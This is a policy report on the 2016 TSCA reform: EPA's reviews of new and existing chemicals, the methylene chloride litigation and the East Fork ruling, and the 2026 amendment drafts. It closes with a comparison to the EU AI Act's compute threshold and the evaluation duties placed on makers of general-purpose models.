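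By 2012 Lautenberg had introduced reform bills in five consecutive Congresses. After he died in 2013, Senators David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, and Tom Udall, a New Mexico Democrat, took over the negotiations. President Obama signed the Act on 22 June 2016. It was the first major environmental law to pass Congress since 1990, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Third Anniversary of the 2016 Amendments to TSCA* (2019).

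### What each side gained

The Act gave industry limits on state law. Once EPA restricts an existing chemical, or formally finds that it poses no unreasonable risk, states generally cannot regulate it differently. States also cannot impose new restrictions on a high-priority chemical while EPA evaluates it, but this pause ends if EPA misses its deadline. The Act preserved state restrictions adopted before 22 April 2016 and California's 1986 warning law, and it lets states apply for waivers.

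These limits have had little effect so far because they depend on EPA finishing its work, and it has finished few rules. In their mostly favourable review of the reform, *What the “New TSCA” Has Accomplished*, Marrapese, Watson and Amick (2026) concede that the promise of a single national standard "has yet to materialize". States have continued to ban PFAS, for example. Clean Water Action's campaign page *Protect the Toxic Substances Control Act from the Chemical Lobby* lists the states' freedom to act among the law's strengths.

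Environmental and health groups gained most of the other changes:

| | 1976 Act | Since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on existing chemicals | EPA had to issue a formal rule, based on findings about risk or exposure | EPA can order companies to test, if it explains why it needs the data |
| New chemicals | Production could begin after 90 days if EPA did nothing | Production must wait for an EPA finding |
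| Existing chemicals | EPA had no duty to review them | EPA must keep at least 20 under evaluation and meet deadlines |
| Unreasonable risk | EPA weighed the risk against the cost of acting | EPA judges the risk without considering cost |
| Choice of restriction | The least burdensome that would give adequate protection | Whatever is needed to remove the unreasonable risk |
| Trade secrets | Claims never expired | Most claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again |

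EPA still considers cost when it chooses a restriction, but not when it decides whether one is needed. In the earlier example, a ban would cost $180 million more than dust controls and save two more lives. The 1991 ruling required EPA to justify that extra cost. Under the 2016 Act, EPA instead asks whether the dust controls would leave an unreasonable risk. If they would, it must restrict the chemical further, though it can grant temporary exemptions for critical uses.

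Companies kept some protection in court. EPA must use the "best available science", and judges still require substantial evidence for its rules.

### Findings on new chemicals

EPA now has to make one of three kinds of finding on each new chemical:

- The chemical presents an unreasonable risk, so EPA must restrict or ban it.
- EPA has too little information, or the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or people and the environment will be exposed to a lot of it. EPA must then issue an order, which can limit the chemical's use, require tests or both.
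- The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, so the company can go ahead.

Michal Freedhoff, who helped negotiate the Act and later ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, told senators that before 2016 about 80% of new chemicals went on sale without a formal safety review (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft*, 2026). She said that sometimes EPA was reasonably confident that a chemical was safe, and sometimes the 90-day review period ran out.

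Missing information now counts against the company, but the Act still does not require a company to test a new chemical before notifying EPA. EPA still estimates the toxicity of many new chemicals from their structure. Clean Water Action says the law requires health and safety data before companies can use chemicals, which is closer to what REACH requires.

EPA must consider "reasonably foreseen" uses as well as those the company intends. In the earlier example, a factory additive that EPA had cleared for sealed equipment ended up in household cleaners. EPA can now ask in advance whether such a use is likely and set conditions. But the Act does not say how likely a use must be to count as foreseeable, and much of the argument about restrictions on new chemicals comes from this omission.

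### Test orders

EPA was slow to use its power to order tests. In January 2021 it ordered tests on nine chemicals already under evaluation, and in March 2022 it sent a second round of orders covering eight of the nine. Three of the second-round orders ended up in court.

In one of these cases, *Vinyl Institute v. EPA* (2024), a trade association challenged EPA's order to test whether the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane harms reproduction in birds. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. cancelled the order in July 2024 and sent the matter back to EPA. The Act requires EPA to explain publicly why it needs new data and to support that explanation with substantial evidence, but EPA had relied partly on nonpublic documents.

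The ruling was a setback for EPA, but it did not bring back the "Catch 22" of the 1976 Act. The judges asked EPA to show its reasons for ordering the study, not to show beforehand that the solvent was dangerous to birds. A better-prepared order could meet that requirement. Still, the case took more than two years, and that delay alone can make a test useless for an evaluation due in three years.

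EPA also ordered tests on several PFAS, starting in June 2022, and companies sued over some of those orders too. Bergeson and Engler say that industry "largely prevailed", and they blame haste and EPA's lack of readiness to run a testing programme. EPA has issued no test orders since October 2024, according to the *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. The firm expects none until companies submit their existing studies on the next group of chemicals. Those studies are not due until May 2027.

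### Fewer and slower decisions on new chemicals

Bergeson and Engler report that EPA made over 700 decisions a year on premanufacture notices before 2016 and an average of 185 a year from 2017 to 2024. The average review since 2016 has taken 512 days (they also give a figure of 502), although the Act allows at most 180. EPA restricted about 24% of new chemicals before the reform and has restricted 85% since.

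The fall from 700 to 185 decisions a year exaggerates the slowdown. Before 2016, a "decision" could mean that EPA had briefly looked at a chemical and dropped it. Companies also send fewer notices than they used to. EPA received 2,623 notices between June 2016 and November 2024, according to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025). That is about 310 a year, so EPA could not have made 700 decisions a year however fast it worked.

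GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that from 2017 to 2022, EPA completed less than 10% of its reviews within the basic 90-day period. On 1 June 2026, EPA had a backlog of 571 submissions, down only slightly from 584 in January.

GAO also interviewed 19 manufacturers, of whom 16 had experienced delays. Eleven said the review process had harmed their relations with customers, and ten said it had hurt them financially. Six said it gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones, a problem GAO had tried to fix in 1994. The sample was too small to represent the whole industry, and GAO did not check all the companies' claims.

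EPA's figures on restrictions differ from the law firm's. By February 2026 the agency had regulated 1,087 new chemicals and prohibited 23, and companies had withdrawn another 491. Marrapese and colleagues put the combined total at 66% of all notices since 2016, including those still under review. That total counts withdrawals, which are not restrictions. The 85% figure probably covers only chemicals that EPA has finished reviewing. Recent figures support the view that few chemicals now go unrestricted. In roughly the first half of 2026, EPA found only 13 submissions "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk, and two of those were for genetically modified microorganisms.

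Richard Engler, who worked at EPA for 17 years before joining the firm, told senators that EPA restricts nearly every chemical that has more than a low hazard, even if almost nobody will be exposed to a harmful amount. He compared this to making every swimmer use a shark cage because sharks live in the ocean. Customers may avoid a chemical that comes with an EPA order, because they have to follow the order's conditions and keep records showing that they did. They can instead keep using an older chemical that has no order, even if it is more dangerous.

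The high rate may also mean that EPA used to let too many chemicals through. Freedhoff linked decades of weak review to contaminated drinking water and toxic waste sites, although many of those problems came from chemicals older than TSCA. Neither percentage shows which standard is better. Comparing them would require tracking the chemicals on the market and measuring exposure and harm under each system, which is difficult because an effective restriction leaves little harm to measure.

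Bergeson and Engler say that some companies now launch new chemicals in Europe first, which they call paradoxical because REACH requires more data. Launching there first makes sense if companies value predictability. A company can estimate the cost of a REACH dossier, and it can sell the chemical once ECHA accepts the dossier as complete. An American notice costs less to prepare, but the company may wait a year or more and cannot be sure what conditions EPA will set.

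### Staff, money and incomplete notices

EPA attributes the delays mainly to a shortage of resources. Before 2016 it could screen new chemicals quickly and concentrate on those that looked dangerous. Congress then required it to make a finding on every new chemical but left the 90-day limit unchanged. The Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) reports that EPA's annual allocation for reviewing chemicals averaged $59.7 million from 2016 to 2022, hardly more than the $58.6 million it had in 2014. In 2024 EPA estimated that its main duties under the Act cost $146.8 million a year. It allocated $96.4 million in 2025 and expected another $4.8 million from fees, which left it about $45 million short.

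Fees were supposed to cover up to a quarter of the cost. A company now pays $37,000 to submit a new chemical, though small companies pay much less, and the makers of an existing chemical share a fee of $4.29 million for its evaluation. When EPA introduced the fees in 2018, it expected them to raise $20 million a year, but they raised between $2.7 million and $5.5 million a year through 2024, except in 2021, when a round of evaluations began.

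Delays can also cost EPA money. In December 2024 it chose five more chemicals for evaluation, but the first half of each fee falls due only after EPA publishes the final plan for that evaluation. By June 2026 it had published none of the five plans. Its power to collect fees was due to expire on 30 September, and it could no longer collect the first halves, about $10.7 million in total, before that date.

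Staffing got worse in 2025. Freedhoff testified that about a quarter of EPA's staff had left within a year, including a third of the lawyers who worked on chemical safety. The part of EPA that runs TSCA had shrunk by about 40 people, from roughly 360 at the end of the Biden administration. EPA's budget request for 2027 would cut about 61 more TSCA positions.

GAO agrees that EPA is short of staff but also blames its management. In 2023 GAO found that EPA had no long-term plan for recruiting and keeping the specialists it needed. In 2025 it found that the division reviewing new chemicals did not follow most of the 13 practices GAO recommends for running a federal programme. *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* (Borst, 2025) reported this as a victory for the manufacturers. But the manufacturers GAO interviewed had also blamed understaffing and inexperienced reviewers, so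 the two explanations overlap.

Companies cause some of the delay too. Engler listed poor submissions among the causes, along with EPA's errors, its limited resources and its reading of the law, though he denied that missing data was the main problem. EPA offers a meeting to help companies prepare a notice, but 14 of GAO's 19 manufacturers had not asked for one. Eight of the 14 said they didn't need it because they had experience or had hired consultants. But 12 of the 19 wanted EPA to explain its process or requirements more clearly. It is hard to say how many of the 512 days each cause accounts for.

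### Progress on existing chemicals

The Act sets a timetable for existing chemicals. EPA has about three years to evaluate a high-priority chemical. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must propose a rule within one year of the evaluation and issue the final rule within two, with limited extensions. At least half of the high-priority chemicals must come from a list of 90 that EPA drew up in 2014. The first ten all came from that list and included asbestos, methylene chloride and trichloroethylene (TCE), a solvent used for degreasing metal and cleaning fabric.

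EPA planned the first ten evaluations on time but met only one of the later deadlines, according to GAO's 2023 report. Bergeson and Engler count 15 final evaluations and five final rules by spring 2026. Their count seems to leave out six evaluations that EPA finished in December 2025. EPA completed another in May 2026, so the total by June was probably 22.

The regulation of TCE, a solvent, shows what the new powers can achieve and how long they take to use. In 2014, EPA found risks from using TCE in degreasing and spot cleaning, and in 2016 it proposed to restrict both uses. It later withdrew the proposal so that it could carry out the broader evaluation that the new law required. The final rule, issued in December 2024, bans 52 of TCE's 54 conditions of use and puts strict limits on the other two.

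Companies, unions or campaign groups challenged all five rules in court:

| Chemical | Status of the court case |
|---|---|
| Methylene chloride | Court struck down the rule in September 2026 |
| Chrysotile asbestos | Court dismissed the challenges in November 2026 without ruling on the evidence |
| TCE | Both sides were still filing arguments in June 2026 |
| Perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent | On hold in June 2026 while EPA prepared to amend the rule |
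| Carbon tetrachloride, a solvent and feedstock | On hold in June 2026 while EPA prepared to amend the rule |

The substantial evidence standard remains a serious obstacle for EPA. In the methylene chloride case, the court threw out both the rule and the risk finding behind it (Bergeson 2026, *The East Fork Decision*). But courts can also use the standard to reject a decision not to regulate. The 2016 Act has a faster procedure for certain chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things, and EPA used it to restrict five, including the flame retardant decaBDE. In May 2026 a federal appeals court sent the decaBDE rule back because EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving some sources of exposure unregulated, including wastewater and recycled products.

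Counting those five, EPA has issued rules on ten existing chemicals in ten years, compared with five chemicals or groups in the previous forty. That is a clear improvement, though the methylene chloride rule no longer stands. But with 20 evaluations under way at a time and three years for each, EPA would complete only about seven a year if it met every deadline. At that rate, it would need about 13 years for the 90 chemicals on its 2014 list and 6,000 years for the roughly 42,000 in active use. Congress did not expect EPA to evaluate them all, so the reform's success depends heavily on whether the agency picks the right ones.

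The deadlines, which the 1976 Act lacked, have helped mainly by giving campaign groups grounds to sue. EPA evaluated HBCD, another flame retardant, in September 2020 and should have proposed a rule within a year, but had not done so by June 2026. After a lawsuit over late evaluations, it agreed to a court order requiring it to complete eleven in 2026, and had finished one by the end of June.

### The attempts to amend the law again in 2026

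EPA's power to charge fees was due to expire, which gave Congress a reason to revisit the law. Republicans on a House subcommittee released a draft bill in January 2026, and Republicans on the Senate environment committee released another in February. Both would renew the fees for about ten years and change how EPA reviews new chemicals.

The House draft would make EPA explain any review that took longer than 90 days and give priority to safer chemicals and those important for supply chains. The Senate draft would create four tiers of review, let approved outside assessors do part of the work, and ease the rules for chemicals made in amounts under 500 kilograms a year.

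Senator Kevin Cramer, who chaired the Senate hearing in March, said delays were driving companies to Europe and China. He described a manufacturer that wanted to recycle all its wastewater but had to burn it to comply with EPA's conditions. Senator John Curtis said some aircraft had to use a chemical that was worse for the environment in the cargo hold, although EPA had approved a safer one for the passenger cabin. David Isaacs of the Semiconductor Industry Association argued that chip factories use tiny quantities of new chemicals inside sealed equipment, and that EPA should judge the chemicals under those conditions. His argument fits the distinction between hazard and exposure well, as long as the chemicals stay in the factories.

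The Senate draft addresses that last problem with a "stewardship" route, under which EPA would approve a chemical only for the uses in the company's application and would not add it to the inventory. Every company in the supply chain would have to follow an enforceable plan. Anyone who wanted to use the chemical for something else would need a new review. This would close the gap that let the factory additive reach household cleaners. Freedhoff liked the idea but thought EPA would have to take staff away from reviewing chemicals to set it up.

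The most disputed change would let EPA restrict a new chemical only if it was "more likely than not" to present an unreasonable risk. EPA now restricts a chemical that "may" present one. Engler, who had suggested the new wording, said that in practice EPA demands about 99% certainty that a chemical is safe. Senator Alex Padilla objected that EPA would be powerless against a chemical with a 45% chance of causing cancer in pregnant women.

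Padilla's example is not quite right. The test could mean that EPA must be more than 50% sure that the risk is unreasonable, and a chance of cancer far below 50% could easily be unreasonable. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse made the better objection that EPA would have to apply the test early in the review, before it had the data. Freedhoff also warned that EPA might be unable to demand the missing information unless it was already fairly sure of the danger. That would bring back the main fault of the 1976 testing rules.

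Opponents had two other complaints about the Senate draft. It would let some chemicals skip review if they were equivalent to ones already on the inventory, most of which EPA has never reviewed. According to Padilla, it would also let some new chemicals go on sale if EPA missed its deadline, as the 1976 Act did. This could become common because EPA is losing staff. Whitehouse said he would accept a simple renewal of the fees if the two parties could not agree on anything else.

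Neither draft had become a formal bill by the end of June. In April, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska had introduced a separate bill, the Sound Science Act, which would add to EPA's duties in evaluating existing chemicals and widen court review. In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken TSCA (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026). In September, two House members, one from each party, introduced a much smaller bill to write EPA's voluntary labelling programme for safer products into law (Bergeson, *Companion Bill to Senate Safer Choice Program Authorization Act Introduced*, 2026). Whether Congress would make broader changes to TSCA was apparently still undecided in mid-November, when Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments for November 2026* (2026) listed "the prospects for legislative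 activity in Congress" as a topic for an industry meeting in December.

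## Methylene chloride: judging the whole chemical or each use

Methylene chloride was one of the first ten chemicals that EPA had to evaluate under the 2016 Act. EPA's 2024 rule on it was the first of the new restrictions to reach oral argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025). The main dispute was whether EPA could find that the solvent as a whole posed an unreasonable risk or had to show this separately for each use it restricted.

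### From 53 findings to one

EPA had already restricted one use in March 2019, when it banned methylene chloride in paint strippers for consumers but not for commercial use. According to NRDC's *Neighbors for Environmental Justice, et al. v. EPA, et al. (Methylene Chloride)*, two mothers whose sons had died from exposure to the solvent sued EPA with several campaign groups. The groups argued that the law required EPA to protect workers too. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that their case was premature.

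EPA published the full evaluation in June 2020, during President Trump's first term, with a separate finding for each of 53 conditions of use. The agency concluded that 47 posed an unreasonable risk to health and six did not, according to Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*.

In November 2022, under President Biden, EPA replaced the separate findings with a single finding that methylene chloride, as a whole chemical, presents an unreasonable risk. It also stopped assuming that workers wear protective equipment. EPA did not redo the 2020 evaluation, so the new finding relied on the same studies of hazard and exposure.

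The change mattered most for the six uses that EPA had cleared, which it had no basis for restricting under the separate findings. The single finding let EPA restrict any use that contributed to the overall risk, and the 2024 rule covered all 53 uses.

### The 2024 rule

The rule banned 40 uses, including all remaining consumer uses and most industrial and commercial ones. Fortune (2024) reported that consumer uses had to end within a year and most of the other banned uses within two. The remaining 13 uses, which included manufacture, laboratory work and disposal, could continue if employers monitored the air and kept exposure below new limits. EPA explained that companies had submitted data showing that many of these uses could meet the limits. It also gave NASA a ten-year exemption for emergencies when no safer substitute was available.

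EPA's limits were far lower than OSHA's:

| Average concentration in the air a worker breathes | OSHA limit | EPA's 2024 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Over eight hours | 25 parts per million | 2 parts per million |
| Over 15 minutes | 125 parts per million | 16 parts per million |

The eight-hour limit protects against harm that builds up over years, such as cancer and liver damage. The 15-minute limit protects against sudden effects, since a high dose of methylene chloride can make a person lose consciousness and stop breathing. One limit can't cover both kinds of harm. Suppose a worker breathes 60 parts per million for 15 minutes while cleaning a tank, then clean air for the rest of the shift. The eight-hour average is only about 1.9 parts per million, which meets EPA's limit, but the 15-minute average is almost four times the limit for that period.

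EPA estimated that the rule would cost $37 million a year, not counting business closures, and bring benefits worth about $25 million, both at a 3% discount rate. Before the 2016 reform, that gap might have been enough to block the rule. But the $25 million covered only liver cancer, lung cancer and deaths from sudden exposure. EPA put no value on reductions in other liver disease or nervous system damage because it could not estimate how large they would be.

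### How respirators change the risk estimate

Whether a use looks dangerous can depend entirely on what EPA assumes about protective equipment. Suppose the air in a workshop contains 20 parts per million of methylene chloride, which OSHA allows, and treat EPA's limit of 2 as the safe level. Without a respirator, a worker's hazard quotient is 20 ÷ 2 = 10. A respirator that cuts the amount inhaled by a factor of 25 lowers the exposure to 0.8 and the quotient to 0.4, so the workshop passes if EPA assumes that everyone wears one.

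Now suppose the worker takes the respirator off for one hour of the eight. The average exposure is (7 × 0.8 + 1 × 20) ÷ 8 = 3.2, and the quotient is 1.6, so the workshop fails.

In the 2020 evaluation, EPA assumed that workers always wore respirators in nearly 30 uses. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) calculated that this assumption lowered 74% of the risk estimates for those uses. EDF also objected that EPA treated an added cancer risk of up to 1 in 10,000 as acceptable for workers. EPA's usual benchmark for the general population is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1 million.

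Neither assumption about respirators is realistic for every workplace. A chemical plant with a safety department may well enforce their use, while a self-employed contractor refinishing a bathtub may not own one. A workplace can also comply with OSHA's limit without respirators. At 20 parts per million, the workshop is already below the limit, so its owner would generally not have to provide them. EPA could have estimated how often workers wear respirators in each use of the chemical, but that would have required evidence from each kind of workplace.

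### The case for judging the whole chemical

Eleven states, the District of Columbia and New York City supported the rule in a January 2025 court brief (Vermont Attorney General's Office, 2025). They described severe health risks to their residents and argued that EPA was right to consider the chemical's risks as a whole.

Someone who degreases metal with methylene chloride at work may also use an adhesive containing it at home, and exposures that are each acceptable can add up to too much. The Act's wording gives this argument some support, because it requires EPA to regulate a chemical if making, processing, distributing, using or disposing of it, or "any combination of such activities", presents an unreasonable risk.

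The 2020 evaluation had left out much of this combined exposure. EDF (2020) complained that EPA ignored risks to the general public from releases that its other laws, such as those on air and water, might cover. EPA's scientific advisers had called the omission a serious deficiency.

There is also a good argument against assuming that workers wear respirators. If EPA counts on respirators when it judges the risk, it may find no unreasonable risk, and then it has no power under TSCA to require them. The finding would depend on a protection that no rule guaranteed. EPA can leave respirators out of the risk finding and still consider them later, when it chooses the restrictions.

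The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued because it thought the rule was too weak (Lotshaw, 2024, *Trade Group, Enviros Clash Over EPA Methylene Chloride Rule*). Liz Hitchcock of the campaign group Toxic-Free Future welcomed the bans but told Fortune that too many workers would still be exposed.

### The case for judging each use

The American Chemistry Council and two paint companies, East Fork Enterprises and Epic Paint, challenged the rule from the other side. The Council said EPA had banned most applications for no valid reason.

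The industry mainly argues that a finding about the whole chemical can hide large differences in exposure between uses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief East Fork Enterprises Inc. v. EPA* argued that EPA's approach overstated the risk, ignored precautions companies already took, and led to restrictions stricter than necessary. It also accused EPA of failing to coordinate with OSHA and disregarding costs.

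The Act's wording also helps the industry. EPA must evaluate a chemical under its conditions of use and may restrict it only "to the extent necessary" to remove the unreasonable risk. EPA would struggle to judge how much restriction a use needs without knowing how much risk that use poses. *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief United Steel ... Union v. EPA* (2024), filed earlier in a separate case about EPA's evaluation procedures, argues that several other parts of the Act also call for findings on individual uses.

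The six cleared uses are the industry's best example. EPA found in 2020 that they posed no unreasonable risk, and later regulated them on the basis of the same evaluation. It did so because it no longer assumed that workers wore respirators, but the companies could fairly ask what evidence supported the new assumption.

The complaint that EPA regulated harmless activities is much weaker for the other 47 uses. EPA had found an unreasonable risk in each of them separately, even when it assumed that many workers always wore respirators. For those uses, the companies had to rely on their other argument, that a ban was excessive because workplace controls would have been enough.

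The states' argument also has a gap. Combined exposure is a good reason for EPA to evaluate a chemical as a whole, but EPA had not done that, and instead based a single finding on an evaluation that left out much of the public's exposure.

### The ruling in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*

Trump was president again by the time the Fifth Circuit heard the case. In May 2025 EPA told the court that it was reconsidering two positions in its written defence and would not argue for them, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). These were apparently the whole-chemical finding and the assumption about protective equipment. EPA defended most of its other positions at the hearing on 3 June. One judge called the rule "a very, very, very stringent regulation", Borst reported in *Judges grill Trump admin over ‘blurry’ defense of toxics rule*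 (2025).

On 15 September 2026, a unanimous panel vacated the rule and the risk finding and sent them back to EPA. It also rejected the Sierra Club's request for a stricter rule. Jones (*Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, 2026) and Bergeson describe the main holdings.

The court held that EPA must judge each condition of use. EPA cannot restrict a use based only on a broad conclusion about the chemical; it must connect its evidence of unreasonable risk to that use.

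The judges found no substantial evidence for EPA's assumption that workers go without protective equipment, and they thought it conflicted with OSHA's standards and EPA's own past practice. The same court had similarly said in 1991 that EPA must assume reasonable enforcement of workplace rules. But the judges did not say in the new ruling that respirators always work or that workers always wear them. EPA can presumably still assume poor protection in a particular trade if surveys or inspection records support it.

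The judges also read "to the extent necessary" as a real limit on EPA's choice of restrictions. They thought EPA had come too close to blanket bans and near-zero risk without showing that such severe measures were necessary for each use. They compared EPA's exposure limits with OSHA's and questioned whether EPA had justified the difference. An agency may set a stricter limit than OSHA, but it has to explain why the risk requires one.

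This holding partly revives the 1991 asbestos ruling, because EPA must again explain why a milder measure would not be enough, but now based on risk rather than cost. Suppose a use exposes workers to 10 parts per million, and 2 is the highest level EPA can defend as safe. If ventilation would reduce exposure to 1.5, EPA would have trouble justifying a ban. If the best ventilation would reduce it only to 4, a ban might be necessary, whatever it cost.

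Finally, the court sharply criticized EPA's risk assessment and found that it did not meet the Act's requirement to use the best available science. Bergeson stresses that, under the substantial evidence standard, EPA cannot dismiss information in its own record without a robust justification. For example, EPA would need good reasons to reject a manufacturer's air measurements showing low exposure.

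### What the ruling leaves open

EPA can still regulate methylene chloride. The court did not find the solvent safe or set an exposure limit. EPA could issue a new rule with a finding for each use, starting from the 2020 evaluation's findings on 47 uses. It may have to redo some of the estimates, however, because the court criticized the risk assessment. According to Jones, EPA had apparently not announced its next step by mid-November.

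Meanwhile, companies don't have to follow the bans, the deadlines or the exposure limits. According to Fortune's timetable, most of the bans had already taken effect when the court vacated them, so companies that had stopped using the solvent could start again. Some probably won't, because they have paid to reformulate their products. The 2019 ban on consumer paint strippers was a separate rule and should still be in force.

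Hitchcock (2026), in *Court’s methylene chloride decision leaves public health in danger*, complains that the ruling makes EPA start over after 12 years of work. Part of that delay arose because two administrations disagreed about how to judge the chemical, and the second change of policy came after EPA had finished the rule and defended it in writing.

Other appeals courts could still read the Act differently. It is also unclear whether EPA may restrict several uses that are each acceptable alone but together expose the same people to too much. The Act's reference to "any combination" of activities suggests that it may. EPA would probably need evidence that the exposures overlap, such as a survey showing how many metalworkers also use the solvent at home.

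EPA may avoid some of these questions by revising its other rules before a court answers them. In December 2025 the Fifth Circuit paused the case over the rule on perchloroethylene, the dry-cleaning solvent, so that EPA could revise parts of the rule, including its limit of 0.14 parts per million (Bloomberg Law's *Court Stays Perchloroethylene Case So EPA Can Revise Rule* (2025)). According to the Environmental Law Institute, some challengers had opposed an earlier request for an indefinite pause because companies would have to obey the existing rule in the meantime.

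### Upstream duties and proof for each use

TSCA lets EPA regulate a chemical before it reaches users, and much of the methylene chloride rule worked this way. EPA prohibited companies from making, processing or distributing the solvent for consumer use, and required suppliers to notify their customers of the restrictions. It did not try to police what people did at home, which would have meant finding everyone who might use the solvent, a much harder task than stopping it at a few factories and warehouses.

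However, upstream restrictions do not cleanly separate one use from another. When EPA banned consumer paint strippers in 2019, a solvent makers' association complained that the method also affected commercial users, whom EPA had not meant to restrict. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, rejected that complaint in 2021, so EPA can sometimes restrict supply even when doing so affects other uses.

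*East Fork* concerns the evidence EPA needs before it can impose such restrictions. One set of toxicity studies can serve all 53 uses, but EPA must also know the exposure in each, and the companies that use the solvent hold most of that information. If each of the 20 chemicals in a round of evaluations had 53 uses, EPA would have to make 1,060 separate findings.

REACH also covers individual uses, but it leaves most assessments to the companies that make or use the chemicals. Under TSCA, EPA has to make each finding itself.

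## The European Union's duties for makers of general-purpose AI models

REACH requires chemical companies to assess their own products, and the European Union has taken a similar approach to AI. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, has one set of duties for companies that build AI systems for sensitive uses, such as medicine or hiring, and another for companies that make general-purpose models. The makers of the most powerful models must test them for dangerous abilities but can release them without anyone's approval.

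### Why a law about uses gained rules for models

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by what they were for. It would have banned a few uses, put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones and left most others alone. A company selling software that ranks job applicants, for instance, would have had to document it, test it and arrange for human oversight.

A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so its maker could have avoided the heavy duties. A small company that built a hiring tool on the model would have had to answer for software it could not fully inspect. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the problem hard to ignore. The Parliament's version of June 2023 added duties for makers of large models, while France, Germany and Italy wanted them to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. According to European Sources Online, the Parliament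 and the national governments reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The deal put light duties on makers of all general-purpose models and heavier ones on makers of the most powerful.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* justifies the second layer on the ground that one model can underlie many products. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, think regulators should target uses rather than models. They call rules for models "broad in scope, but shallow in substance" because a model's uses, from hiring to children's stories, have so little in common that the rules can refer only to technical features such as the model's size, which predict harm poorly.

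Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, arguing that training gives a model its dangerous abilities, that every product built on the model inherits them, and that nobody can see them by looking at one product. Wang and colleagues are right about invented drug doses, which somebody has to test for in the hospital tool itself. Their argument is much weaker for the ability to break into computer networks, which the model has regardless of how its buyers use it.

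### The duties

Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must:

- write technical documentation, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models
- tell downstream developers what the model can and cannot do, so that they can meet their own duties
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the material used for training

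If the model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, its maker must also:

- evaluate it, partly by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and tampering

The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Schwab and colleagues compared twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own and found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

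### The threshold of 10^25 operations

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, or individual steps of arithmetic. Developers often estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25, so the heavier duties apply, although the extra text probably changes the model's abilities only slightly.

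The amount of computing used in training is a rough measure of a model's capability, as tonnage under REACH is of exposure to a chemical. It is useful because developers know it before they run any safety tests. But training methods improve, and if a new method halves the computing needed for a given ability, a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations could match the second model above and stay below the threshold. Recital 111 of the Act therefore calls for adjusting the threshold over time and adding direct measures of capability.

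The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of 60 independent experts. A maker above the threshold can argue that its model poses no such risk, but must show this from the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The burden of proof therefore depends on the size of the training run, falling on the maker above 10^25 and on the Commission below it.

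### The code of practice

The Act describes the duties in general terms and does not list particular tests. Independent experts, in consultation with developers and others, drafted a more detailed code of practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and to send the AI Office a report on each new model with systemic risk around the time of its release. They must also let outside evaluators test the model, unless it is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified.

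Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has not, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). A company that refuses to sign must still meet the Act's duties in some other way and can expect more requests for information. The Commission places more trust in companies that sign, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that following a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

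The arrangement resembles EPA's 1998 voluntary testing programme, which also relied on a threat of compulsion and suffered because EPA was slow to act on that threat.

### What the law requires before release

No authority has to approve a model before release. Its maker runs the evaluations, or hires someone to run them, and decides whether the results are good enough. The maker must also prepare the documentation and, if the model reaches the computing threshold, notify the Commission within two weeks. Under REACH, by contrast, a company has to file a dossier and wait for ECHA to check that it is complete. Releasing a powerful model without evaluating it would break the law, but the model would stay on the market until the AI Office acted.

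At that point, according to Christoph, the AI Office can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The maker must give them access, including to source code if necessary. The AI Office can then order the maker to fix a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a maker up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

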